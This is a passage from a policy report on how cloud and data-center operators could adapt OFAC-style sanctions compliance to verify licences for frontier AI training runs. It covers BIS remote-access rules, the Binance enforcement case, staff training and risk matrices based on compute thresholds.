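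This exclusion is hard to enforce. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 chips for recommendations and use some of them at night to train a language model. As with a licensed run, the bill would not show which job the chips were doing. The customer's signed statement would at least make a false claim easier to punish.

### Earlier rules and proposals

BIS long held that renting out computing power was not an export, reasoning that the provider ships nothing to the user. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

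In January 2024 the Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Each provider would have had to certify its identification program to the department every year and report, within 15 days, any transaction it knew of that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of assisting malicious cyber activity.

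Executive Order 14110 had provisionally defined such a model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster within a single data center that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. The cluster-speed condition would have excluded many large runs. For example, the French developer in the table could have passed 10^26 operations in 90 days on 40,000 H100s, but its cluster would have been well below 10^20 operations a second.

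The proposal came closer to a training licence than anything BIS has adopted, because it would have required operators to notice and report particular training runs, though no one would have had to approve them. It would also have covered US data centers, which section 744.24 seems to leave out. But Commerce had not finalised it when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks, which rest on a 2021 order. Commerce could still revive those checks, but it appears not to have issued a final rule.

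BIS did adopt a rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations, also in January 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of closed-weight models, whose developers don't publish the weights, if training them took at least that many operations. A company would have needed permission to send such a model abroad, but not to train it. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule rescinded it.

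In May 2025, BIS issued guidance in place of the Diffusion Rule. BIS warned that firms may need a licence if they know that a cloud provider will use advanced chips to train AI models for a company from a D:5 country, and that the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also listed warning signs, such as a buyer that had never ordered advanced chips before the October 2022 controls, or a data center that could not show it had enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered.

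The guidance linked the chip, the customer and model training, but only for a narrow set of purposes that an operator could rarely confirm. The warning signs were more practical. Greenberg Traurig advised operators to know who owns and uses the chips in their facilities, and to take at least reasonable steps to verify that they comply with the rules.

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its controls on direct sales to China. It announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would review applications for the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and similar chips case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such applications. These are powerful chips, since an H200 has about the same TPP as an H100.

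Federal Register (2026) sets out the new policy's conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold to US customers, and an independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves. The company receiving the chips must also use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. A data center in China therefore has to check its remote users as a condition of a US export licence. BIS would probably find this condition hard to verify, because US officials can inspect the site only if the Chinese government lets them.

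### The dispute over BIS's authority

The November rule may not survive in its present form, because it is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to issue all of it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale argues that the rule appears to also regulate the provision of computing power as a service, even when a foreign company provides it from abroad. That would be a significant exception to the 2009 position.

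Critics have a good argument that BIS did not already have power over remote access through cloud services, because it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand its authority to cover such access. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, but it has not become law.

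One defence of the rule is that section 744.24 is worded as a control on hardware. BIS calls it a logical extension of existing controls, which already required a licence to export advanced chips to restricted companies. This defence seems fairly strong when a supplier ships new chips knowing that a Chinese company will rent them, because the chips are actually exported and BIS has long restricted exports by end use. It is weaker when the chips are already installed and the only change is who logs in to them.

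A second dispute concerns the past. BIS maintains that some of these rentals have needed a licence since October 2023, when it restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. WilmerHale reports that BIS applies this when such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of a data center's computing power, and says violators should disclose it. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes this as a retroactive prohibition, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

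The critics seem to have the better case. Timewell quotes what BIS told a commenter who had raised the problem of cloud access, in the Federal Register of 25 October 2023. BIS said it was concerned and "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response". An agency that believed it had just banned the practice would probably have said so. Operators that relied on the earlier position must now decide whether to disclose rentals they had good reason to think lawful.

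In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that agencies disagreed over it.

A training licence would need a firmer legal basis. BIS can at least base its rules on the export of a chip, but a US developer training a model in a US data center exports nothing. Congress would have to give a regulator explicit power over the provision of computing for large training runs, or the first operator to lose a large contract would have a strong reason to challenge the rule in court. Other countries would need equivalent laws.

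### What an operator could reuse

An operator that complies with section 744.24 will already have several parts of a licence-checking program. It must know each large customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, and it needs a running total of the capacity each one rents across linked sites. If the operator adds hours and utilisation to that total, it can estimate the FLOP a customer has used. New contract clauses can require customers to disclose whom they are working for, which would also help the operator check whether the company named on a licence is the one training the model.

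The operator should record each customer's actual shareholdings, and not only whether the customer passed one ownership test, because the tests differ. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if three blocked persons each own 20 per cent of it. The test in Section 744.24 is whether a company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Three unrelated Chinese investors with 20 per cent each may not make a Singaporean company restricted, although BIS expects the data center's checks to reveal them. A training licence might need a third test, such as whether control of the developer has changed since the regulator approved the run.

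The rule fits cloud providers and GPU clouds better than data-center landlords. A landlord often possesses only the building, so the duty seems to fall mainly on the tenant that owns the servers. Chip suppliers may still ask the landlord who uses the site, and the landlord would need the tenant's help to answer.

But much of the licence check is missing. Under section 744.24, the operator often has to decide for itself whether it needs a licence and, if so, apply for one. BIS provides no licence register where the operator could look up a customer's permission. The rule also imposes no duty when a US or European company trains a frontier model for itself, however large the training run.

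Most importantly, BIS does not license particular training runs. A licence under section 744.24 authorises the supply or use of hardware for a restricted customer. The requirement does not depend on which model the customer trains or how many FLOP the run takes, so a customer with access to 40,000 licensed chips could train one very large model, ten smaller ones or none.

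## Management commitment and staff training

An operator can have all the records section 744.24 calls for and still release chips it should have withheld, if a manager overrules the check or the person taking the order misses the problem. Two of OFAC's five components address these failures. Management commitment is meant to ensure that compliance staff can refuse an order, and training should help other employees recognise the orders that need checking.

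### The five points of management commitment

OFAC calls senior management's support one of the most important factors in a program's success and divides it into five points. The first is that senior managers have reviewed and approved the program. An operator can adopt this unchanged. The approval will be more useful if the program specifies who may release chips for a run above the training threshold and what happens if the licence register has no entry. Managers will find it harder to decide these matters fairly while a large customer is waiting.

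Under the second point, compliance staff need enough authority and autonomy to control the firm's risk, direct reporting lines to senior management, and regular meetings with it. An analyst at a bank has some of this authority automatically, because a flagged payment stays on hold until someone clears the alert. At a compute operator, the people who assign chips to customers usually work in operations and may never speak to compliance. The operator would have to adapt its scheduling software so that a large allocation stays locked until the compliance officer approves it.

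The third point is resources. OFAC looks for a dedicated compliance officer, experienced staff and adequate systems. The officer can hold another post, such as export control officer, so many operators could give the job to someone they already employ. OFAC expects compliance staff to understand complex financial and commercial activities. An operator's staff would also need to convert an order into FLOP and notice when a customer's explanation doesn't fit the number of chips.

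The fourth point, a "culture of compliance", has three parts. Employees can report misconduct to senior management without fear of reprisal, managers discourage misconduct by what they say and do, and the compliance program covers the whole organisation, including senior management. An operator could quickly copy all of this into its policies, but a regulator would struggle to tell whether employees believed those policies.

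Paying staff to report violations may help where trust is lacking. FinCEN can pay people who report sanctions violations 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. If a licensing regime copied this and fined an operator $377,700 a day for a 90-day unlicensed training run, the engineer who reported it could receive between $3.4 million and $10.2 million.

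Finally, managers should take violations and program failures seriously and correct their root causes, with systemic solutions where possible. If a sales office approves an expired licence because it used a week-old copy of the register, the operator could reprimand the salesperson, but another office might make the same mistake. A better solution is to have the scheduling software query the register directly before it releases any chips.

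### Binance

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, had a compliance officer and written policies for most of the period in which it broke US sanctions. According to OFAC (2023), Binance's software matched buyers and sellers by price and time, regardless of where they lived, so it regularly matched users in the United States with users in Iran, Syria, North Korea and other sanctioned places. Between August 2017 and October 2022, Binance processed 1,667,153 such trades, worth about $706 million.

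Binance hired its chief compliance officer in April 2018 and soon adopted policies against serving sanctioned countries. But that September the officer told his deputy that the company still had Iranian customers, and that the chief executive knew this and allowed it. According to the deputy, the chief executive kept saying that compliance was there to make Binance "APPEAR compliant". In 2019 an engineer repeatedly warned the operations manager that users from sanctioned countries were still on the platform.

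The forbidden trades made up less than 0.0028 per cent of Binance's trading volume, and OFAC puts the operating income from them in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Binance had much more to gain from keeping its US traders, who accounted for a substantial part of its volume. In July 2020 the compliance officer explained that new US users should join the company's separate US exchange, but that Binance would push to make an exception for those with very large volumes.

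Each trade counted as a separate violation, so the statutory maximum came to $592 billion, or about $355,000 for an average trade of $424. OFAC found the case egregious, and Binance had not voluntarily disclosed the violations, so the base penalty was the full maximum. The company settled for $968.6 million, about 0.16 per cent of that amount, after OFAC considered its cooperation, its new controls and the small share of its business involved. A payment to the Justice Department covered all but $70 million of the settlement. The IRS, the US tax agency, cites senior management's involvement as one reason for the size of the settlement.

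Binance also had to retain an independent monitor for five years to review its controls and recommend improvements. If Binance materially breaches the agreement, OFAC can seek an additional penalty up to the statutory maximum. Kelley Drye's *Treasury Department Announces Largest Settlement in History and Severe Penalties Against Binance* lists further commitments, including a risk assessment, internal controls, audits, training and a full exit from the United States. Binance's chief executive resigned the day the authorities announced the penalties.

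This case exposes a weakness in OFAC's second point, though it is extreme and doesn't show how common such conduct is. Binance's compliance officer had a direct line to the chief executive and used it in October 2018 to tell him that users from sanctioned countries were on the platform. This achieved little, because the chief executive did not want to enforce the rules. OFAC's definition of senior management can include executives, the board or both, so a firm could follow the framework with a reporting line that ends at the chief executive. A compute operator's compliance officer should also report to directors who don't run the business.

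Even that would not have been enough at Binance, where the officer himself helped conceal the problem. Someone outside the company also needs to see the records, particularly if the company has a lot to gain from a violation.

### An operator that trains its own models

The conflict of interest is most obvious when an operator trains frontier models on its own chips. Its researchers might reserve 60,000 H100s under a licence for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, then decide they need 1.8 × 10^26. The compliance officer would have to keep the chips locked until the regulator amended the licence. If the operator could otherwise rent them out for $3 an hour each, the delay would cost $4.3 million a day, and a competitor might release its model first. The officer's salary and shares may also depend on the model's success.

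The operator also controls all the evidence about its internal runs. When it rents chips to another company, a regulator can compare the operator's records with the customer's contract and invoices, but an internal run may produce no invoice.

The operator could begin by treating its own researchers as outside customers. They would submit a written order stating the licence number, the number of chips and the planned FLOP, and the scheduling software would log the chip-hours they used. The compliance officer would check the order against the register and could withhold the capacity if the two didn't match. Executives could ask the board to review the decision, but the chips would stay locked in the meantime.

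This power is worth little if the chief executive can dismiss the officer for using it. Independent directors should therefore appoint the officer and set the officer's pay, and any dismissal should require their approval. They should not tie that pay to a model's release date or revenue.

An outside party should check the operator's own runs both before and after chips are released. The regulator, or an outside firm it approves, would compare the order with the register and then receive the allocation logs directly from the scheduling software. A summary from the operator would not be enough, because the people writing it might be hiding a violation.

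An operator could reasonably object that the outside firm would learn its plans. The firm wouldn't need the operator's code or data, but it would see the size and timing of training runs, which are valuable to a competitor. It would need strict confidentiality rules and could not also work on a rival developer's model plans. Reviewing the logs would not reveal everything, since the operator could record one large run as several smaller jobs.

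A regulator might instead forbid operators to train frontier models. This would remove the conflict, but it would require some of the world's largest technology companies to split up. A developer would still have strong influence over an operator that depended on its business.

### A cloud with one dominant customer

Sean (2026), in *Customer Concentration, Explained*, reports that in the September 2026 quarter the largest customer provided 30 per cent of revenue at CoreWeave and 33 per cent at Nebius, both specialised GPU clouds. Losing such a customer would be serious. CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion and operating income of $207 million for the quarter, so its largest customer brought in about $1.1 billion, more than five times the company's operating income.

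Large customers also help pay for new data centers. CoreWeave expected to receive about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the following three months. According to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026), CoreWeave's chief executive said prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most of the company's spending in 2027. If a cloud provider withheld chips from a customer that had paid in advance, the customer might demand its money back after the provider had spent it.

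However, the same chief executive said that CoreWeave could immediately sell all its capacity to waiting buyers. If so, the company could replace a customer it refused, perhaps at a higher price. A large customer therefore may not always get its way, but a compliance program can't depend on a chip shortage that may end within a year or two.

The pressure would be greater at a cloud provider that earned most of its revenue, say 60 per cent, from one developer. Suppose the developer's licence expires on a Friday. The developer assures the provider that the regulator will renew it on Monday, and asks for 40,000 chips on Saturday, as planned. The provider's chief executive could easily persuade himself that two days don't matter, especially if the developer is deciding whether to extend its contract.

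The compliance officer would need the same power to withhold capacity as one at an operator that trains its own models. The contract should also say that the cloud provider owes no compensation when it withholds chips because the register has no valid entry, and how to treat the customer's prepayments. A dominant customer might refuse such a clause, so the law should require it in every contract above the threshold. The customer could then not avoid the clause by moving to another operator under the same law, though it could still look for one abroad.

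Sales commissions create a smaller version of the same conflict. A cloud provider could pay commissions only after the compliance officer has approved the order, which would give salespeople a reason to send complete information early.

If the regulator also knew which clouds depend on one customer, it could check their orders first. Sean points out that a company's public filing may identify a large customer only by a letter, so operators would have to give the regulator the name.

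### The White House Accord

Several AI companies have agreed to a somewhat similar structure for overseeing their models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document that the president called "self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and imposes no new regulatory requirements.

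The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised to adopt:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
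2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The fourth layer improves on OFAC's framework because the people who check the controls report to independent directors as well as to the executives they may have to criticise. A compute operator could copy this arrangement almost unchanged.

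But the four layers concern the behaviour of models, and none covers whether a customer may use a large number of chips. They also do not explicitly allow the internal team to stop a training run. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, so each company can largely decide how strict its own audit will be. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave, which all rent out AI chips on a large scale, have not signed the accord.

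CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, but said only that they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies agree on the standards for the audits.

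According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The people who understand the technology best will therefore help write the standards, but they also have an interest in keeping them easy to meet. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its commitments into law. A licensing regime would need legally binding commitments from the start, since a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive.

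### Training four groups of people

Independent directors can do little if staff don't tell the compliance officer about an order. OFAC recommends yearly training specific to each job. This training should also explain employees' responsibilities and be followed by a test. High-risk employees should receive more specialised training, and everyone should have easy access to the materials. If a test or audit reveals a failure, the firm should promptly retrain the people involved or take other corrective action.

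OFAC's framework extends training, where appropriate, to outsiders such as clients, suppliers and business partners. For a compute operator, the most important outsiders would be resellers, which rent its chips and then rent them out to others.

An operator could adopt this structure unchanged but would have to write new material. The examples in the table assume that H100s achieve 40 per cent of their peak performance, as in the earlier calculations.

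| Group | What they might see | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sales staff | Two companies with the same owner each order 17,000 chips for 90 days. Each order allows about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but together they exceed 10^26. | Tell compliance about both orders before signing either contract. |
| Capacity planners | A customer with 25,000 chips for 90 days asks for another 30 days. This raises its possible total from 7.7 × 10^25 to about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. | Hold the extension until compliance has checked the register. |
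| Site engineers | A customer asks them to connect two clusters that it rented for separate projects. | Report the request directly to compliance as well as to their manager. |
| Resellers | A buyer of several thousand chips won't say who will use them. | Withhold the chips and tell the operator. |

Employees only have to recognise that, in these situations, someone should ask whether the customer needs a licence. None of the situations proves that it does, because the chips may be doing several jobs.

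Sales staff are probably the group at highest risk, because they hear about an order first and often earn a commission on it. Capacity planners are easier to overlook, but even if the sales team checked the original order properly, an extension can cross the threshold months later without a new contract. Engineers need a way to report that doesn't depend on their manager. At Binance, an engineer repeatedly warned an operations manager about users who nevertheless stayed on the platform.

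A data-centre landlord would have to train different people, because it has no capacity planners and its sales staff lease space and power. Its engineers may be the only employees who see a tenant bring in thousands of servers, so they should know roughly how many AI chips a given power supply can support.

Resellers' staff are the hardest to train effectively because they work for another company and may lose a sale if they ask too many questions. An operator can make training a condition of the contract and refuse to supply a reseller whose staff have not completed it. The operator should also require the reseller to name its large customers, because otherwise it would have to trust that the staff were applying their training.

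### Whether yearly training is enough

OFAC describes training as an integral part of a successful program, but its framework offers no evidence that a yearly course changes what employees do. The tests OFAC recommends are a limited measure, because an employee may correctly define structuring in a quiz and still fail to recognise a split order when the customer has a plausible explanation and wants the chips the same day.

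Training should help most where people make honest mistakes, such as misreading a rule or not realising that it applies to them. OFAC found both among the root causes of past violations. Training would have done much less at Binance, where the chief executive and the compliance officer understood the sanctions rules well enough to discuss how to avoid them. Binance now requires sanctions training for new employees and at least yearly training for everyone, but its new compliance leadership and outside monitor address the management problem more directly.

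A bank analyst may review possible matches every day, but a salesperson at a compute operator might go a year or more without seeing an order above the training threshold, and could forget much of the course before needing it. Short exercises every few months would probably work better than one long session, particularly if they used realistic orders.

An operator could test whether training helps salespeople spot split orders by training a randomly chosen half of its 200 salespeople in January and the other half in July, and sending all of them a disguised split order in April. If 75 of the 100 trained employees alerted compliance, compared with 60 of the others, the difference would be just large enough that it would be unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller operator could not learn much from its own staff alone, but several operators could run the same exercise and combine their results.

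An operator should use software where it can replace staff memory. The scheduling system can add up a customer's chips and hours and lock any extension that might take the total above 10^26 FLOP, even if the planner has forgotten their training. Software is less useful for noticing that two customers have the same owner or that a buyer's story has changed, so staff training should concentrate on those cases.

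## Risk assessment when few customers can train a frontier model

A large cloud provider may have 100,000 business customers and only a handful of staff to check them. Software can add up every customer's chip-hours, but staff have to investigate ownership and question doubtful explanations, and they cannot do this for every customer. In OFAC's framework, a firm uses a risk assessment to decide where its staff should look.

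### What OFAC asks a firm to review

OFAC recommends that the review cover the whole firm, including its customers, suppliers, intermediaries, products and locations. The firm should have a method for analysing the risks it finds and should repeat the review often enough to keep up with them, though OFAC sets no fixed interval.

A compute operator could use OFAC's risk headings, which include products, intermediaries and location. Bare-metal clusters and confidential computing carry more risk than its other products because the operator sees less of what customers do with them. Its main intermediaries are resellers. Location would matter less than it does for sanctions, since a developer in California would need a training licence as much as one in Shenzhen, but the operator would still have to know which of its sites a customer can link together.

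OFAC also wants firms to rate customers, or groups of customers, when the relationship begins. The firm combines what the customer says about itself with its own research, then uses the rating to decide how closely and how often to check the customer later. A bank might give the Ohio furniture importer a moderate rating because it pays suppliers abroad, and review the account once a year. Annual reviews could be too slow for a compute operator, because a customer's rating could be wrong within a few months. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that work may move between connected sites and that intermediaries may obscure who receives the computing power.

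Mergers call for a new risk assessment, and OFAC reports that firms have had many problems with them. Suppose a cloud provider rents 1,200 H100s to a customer, then buys a smaller GPU cloud that rents the same customer another 1,000. Neither company had much reason to look closely at this customer, but the merged company is renting it 2,200 chips. OFAC expects a firm to find and resolve compliance issues before the deal closes. The two companies may still be competitors then, so they might need an outside adviser to compare their customer lists.

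The firm should also update its assessment after a violation or a failed audit. If an operator discovers that one reseller hid a large user, it should reconsider its rating of every reseller with a similar contract.

An operator could adopt these procedures almost unchanged. It would have more trouble deciding what counts as high risk, because OFAC wrote its published guidance on this with banks in mind.

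### OFAC's risk matrix

OFAC first issued its risk matrix for banks in January 2006. According to WilmerHale's *OFAC Issues Final Rule on Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines*, OFAC later consolidated it for use by all financial institutions. US bank examiners have their own version of the first part, FFIEC's *Quantity of Risk Matrix*, which helps them judge how likely a bank is to encounter a sanctions problem. These are three of OFAC's rows, slightly shortened:

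| | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customers** | Stable, well-known and local | Changing because of new branches or a domestic merger | Numerous, fluctuating and international |
| **Funds transfers** | Few, and none international | A moderate number, possibly a few international | Many, including international ones |
| **History** | No OFAC actions and no sign of a violation | A few actions in the last five years, but the bank has fixed the problems | Several recent actions, and the bank has not fixed the problems |

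OFAC assigns no points or weights to the rows of the matrix, so a bank has to judge how they combine. A second part of the matrix covers the quality of the bank's compliance program, with rows on staffing, training and independent testing.

The rows shown here would mislead a compute operator. A GPU cloud might have only one large customer, a well-known developer that places four orders a year. With a stable customer base, few transactions and no past violations of the licensing rules, the operator would rate as low risk on every row, even though all four orders might be for runs above the training threshold. OFAC's matrix mostly reflects how many chances a bank has to make a mistake and does not account for how much harm a single mistake could do.

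### What "risk-based" means

A compliance program is risk-based if the firm spends more effort checking the customers and transactions it considers riskier. Some low-risk activity therefore gets little scrutiny, and the firm accepts that it will miss some violations there.

The justification for risk assessment is that staff time is limited. Suppose an hour spent reviewing a high-risk customer has a 1 in 100 chance of uncovering a violation, and an hour spent on a low-risk customer has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A bank with 100 hours will find about one violation if it spends them all on high-risk customers, and probably none if it spends them all on low-risk ones.

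OFAC approves of banks adjusting their checks to the level of risk. Its matrix rates a bank's screening policies highest when they take into account the risk of each type of transaction. But the prohibition still covers every payment, and a bank is strictly liable for a payment it let through because the customer seemed safe.

Regulators also use "risk-based" more loosely. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud providers treated an identification program as risk-based if it was appropriate to the provider's size, products and customer base. This would be a poor standard for training licences if operators took size to mean revenue or staff, because a company with 50 employees could rent 33,000 H100s to a single developer, enough for a run above the threshold.

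### Why it may fail for training licences

Someone who opposes a risk-based approach to training licences could argue from three premises:

1. The licence requirement applies to every run above the threshold, however trustworthy the developer seems.
2. One missed run may do great harm.
3. Operators have no record of past violations from which to estimate the risk of another.

If these are true, an operator should not skip the check on a large run because it considers the customer low-risk.

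The universal requirement is little reason by itself to abandon risk assessment, because sanctions also apply to every payment and OFAC still recommends a risk-based approach. The requirement also doesn't specify how thorough each check should be. Looking up a licence in the register might take a few minutes, while tracing a developer's shareholders could take days. An operator could look up the licence for every large run and trace shareholders only in doubtful cases.

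The argument from harm is stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs $10,000 and a missed run would cause $1 billion of damage. The check is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing that run. Many unlicensed runs might harm nobody, and the threshold would not catch every dangerous project. Egan and Heim note that some models trained with much less compute already raise concerns about biochemical weapons and cyberattacks. But an operator can't tell in advance which large run will be harmful. When the possible damage is so large, it would have to be almost certain about a customer to justify skipping a cheap check.

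The lack of a record makes that certainty impossible. Suppose an operator has handled 20 orders above the threshold and found no violations. Even if 14 per cent of such orders were violations, it would still see 20 clean orders in a row about one time in 20:

0.86^20 ≈ 0.05

The operator has so few customers that its clean record is consistent with a violation rate anywhere from zero to about 14 per cent. A bank that has screened a million payments can estimate its risk much more precisely. An operator can also miss mistakes in its ratings, because if it rarely checks trusted customers, it is unlikely to find a reason to stop trusting them.

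Operators could use some evidence from export controls. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists red flags based on real schemes to divert chips. But those schemes mostly involved concealing who would receive the chips or where they would go, so they provide little evidence about whether a well-known developer, using its own name, would train a model 50 per cent larger than its licence allows.

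The argument holds for large runs. An operator should check all of them, and use risk ratings only to decide which ones need more than the standard check. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly propose that cloud providers refuse above-threshold compute to any user who has not passed verification.

### Why most customers can wait

None of this gives an operator a reason to investigate all 100,000 customers. A small company that rents one server with eight H100s and runs them day and night at 40 per cent of their peak would need about 1,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The operator can safely give the company little attention, even if it is dishonest, because it rents so little compute.

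At the same utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. An operator could reasonably start checking customers at a quarter of that, or 17.5 million H100-hours in any twelve months. A customer would reach this threshold by renting 2,000 H100s for a year or 8,100 for 90 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines large-scale compute use at a similar level, as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months.

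The line is below the training threshold because a customer may split a run among operators. If it divides 10^26 FLOP among four, at least one must supply a quarter or more, but a customer that used ten could stay below the line at each. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that cloud providers share information to catch this, much as financial firms share signs of fraud. Egan and Heim support the idea but warn that US antitrust law may restrict sharing between competitors, so the government would need to say what it allows.

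Suppose that 200 of the operator's 100,000 customers hold enough chips to reach the threshold. Together they would need the equivalent of at least 400,000 H100s for a year, so only a very large cloud could serve them all. Suppose also that the operator's check wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent customers, and that an analyst needs two hours to clear each false alert.

| Customers checked | False alerts | Time to clear them |
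|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | About 1,000 | 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one analyst |
| The 200 largest | About 2 | 4 hours |

If two of the 200 are planning unlicensed runs and the check catches both, about half the alerts in the smaller group will be real. If the operator checks every customer, only about 1 alert in 500 will be real, and an analyst who has dismissed several hundred false alerts may well dismiss the real one too.

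The operator could make much better use of an analyst's 2,000 hours a year by giving each of the 200 large customers a ten-hour review, without relying on software to choose among them.

Several proposals already limit checks according to how much compute a customer uses. Egan and Heim would have providers monitor usage continuously and start the KYC process before a customer reaches the threshold. California's SB 1047 would have required operators to assess a customer's intentions once the customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

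The threshold would need regular review. As chips improve, more customers will reach 17.5 million H100-hours' worth of computing, and their number could grow from 200 to 2,000. *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests tying such limits to a known quantity, such as annual compute production, to keep the number of checks manageable. However, Egan and Heim point out that better training methods may let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A regulator could not satisfy both concerns with an automatic formula.

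### A sample matrix for a compute operator

Every customer above the training threshold gets the full check, so the operator needs risk ratings mainly for those below it. Most of these customers are harmless, but a few may be part of a larger project. For example, 20 companies could each rent 1,650 H100s for 90 days. Each would use about 5 per cent of the threshold, but together they could train a model with just over 10^26 FLOP.

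The matrix below is illustrative, and no regulator has published one like it. It rates a single customer, whereas OFAC's matrix rates a whole bank. The last column shows which parts are published warning signs and which are new.

| Factor | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held together | Fewer than 100 H100s | 100 to 750 | More than 750 | New; the top limit is close to the export-control threshold |
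| Network between them | Separate servers | One small cluster with fast links | Fast links between all the chips, or a request to join clusters | Adapted from a suggestion by Egan and Heim and the linked-data-center rule |
| Length of reservation | Less than a week | One week to 30 days | More than 30 days, or repeated renewals | New |
| Resale rights | The contract forbids resale | The customer may resell and names its large users | The customer may resell but won't name them | BIS red flag about Chinese users, extended to all large users |
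| Ownership | Official records confirm the owners | Several layers of companies, with documents that explain them | The customer refuses to identify its owners or gives incomplete answers | BIS red flag about a customer's headquarters and parent, extended to all owners |
| Change of use | Use fits the stated purpose | Sudden growth with a plausible reason | An unexplained change from running models to training them | Egan and Heim |

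The ratings for number of chips, network and length of reservation suggest a large training run only if all three are high, so an operator should not simply count the high ratings. All three factors affect how large a run the customer could train, so one high rating may mean little. For example, an animation studio that rents 900 chips for two days uses less than 0.1 per cent of the H100-hours in a run at the threshold.

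Resale, ownership and change of use differ from the other rows because each can show that the operator's other information is wrong. For example, if the operator doesn't know who owns a customer with 1,650 chips, it can't tell whether that customer is independent or one of twenty such companies with the same owner. A single high rating on any of these three rows should be enough for an analyst to investigate if the customer has at least 100 chips. A developer using smaller accounts would need more than 330 of them to assemble 33,000 chips, and few would attempt it.

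The operator could match its checks to each customer's risk rating. A low-risk customer would go through automatic identity checks when it signed up, and a moderate-risk customer would also explain its purpose in writing and have a yearly review. A high-risk customer would get no more chips until an analyst had resolved the problem. The software would keep a running total of every customer's compute use, so even a low-risk customer could not cross the licensing threshold unnoticed on a single account.

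Operators need to check ownership with particular care. Greenberg Traurig explains that the 2024 proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who has substantial control over a customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. If the same five people each owned 20 per cent of two customers, an operator that recorded only larger shareholdings might never connect the two customers.

Some of BIS's red flags would be less useful here. BIS warns about buyers that had no advanced chips before October 2022, and it advises checking when a customer was incorporated. These checks may help to identify a trading company set up to evade export controls, but they would also make every AI developer founded in 2023 look suspicious. Other red flags would fit easily into the ownership row, such as a company having almost no online presence or sharing an address with a sanctioned party.

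A data-center landlord would have to measure a customer's capacity by electrical power instead of chip count. BIS advises exporters to look more closely at data centers that can run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can support around 7,000 chips, which would take more than 13 months to perform 10^26 FLOP. A landlord that wanted to use the same threshold as a cloud provider would start checking at about 2.8 megawatts, the power needed for 2,000 chips. It would have to lower that figure whenever new chips did more computation per watt.

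Ratings also create evidence, because a firm that ignores a red flag may be treated as having had reason to know of a violation (Mondaq, 2025). An operator that rated a customer high-risk and then did nothing would have documented its own negligence, so it might be tempted to understate customers' risk. A regulator could limit this by specifying facts that always require a high rating, such as a refusal to name the company's owners.

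## Checking a licence before chips are released

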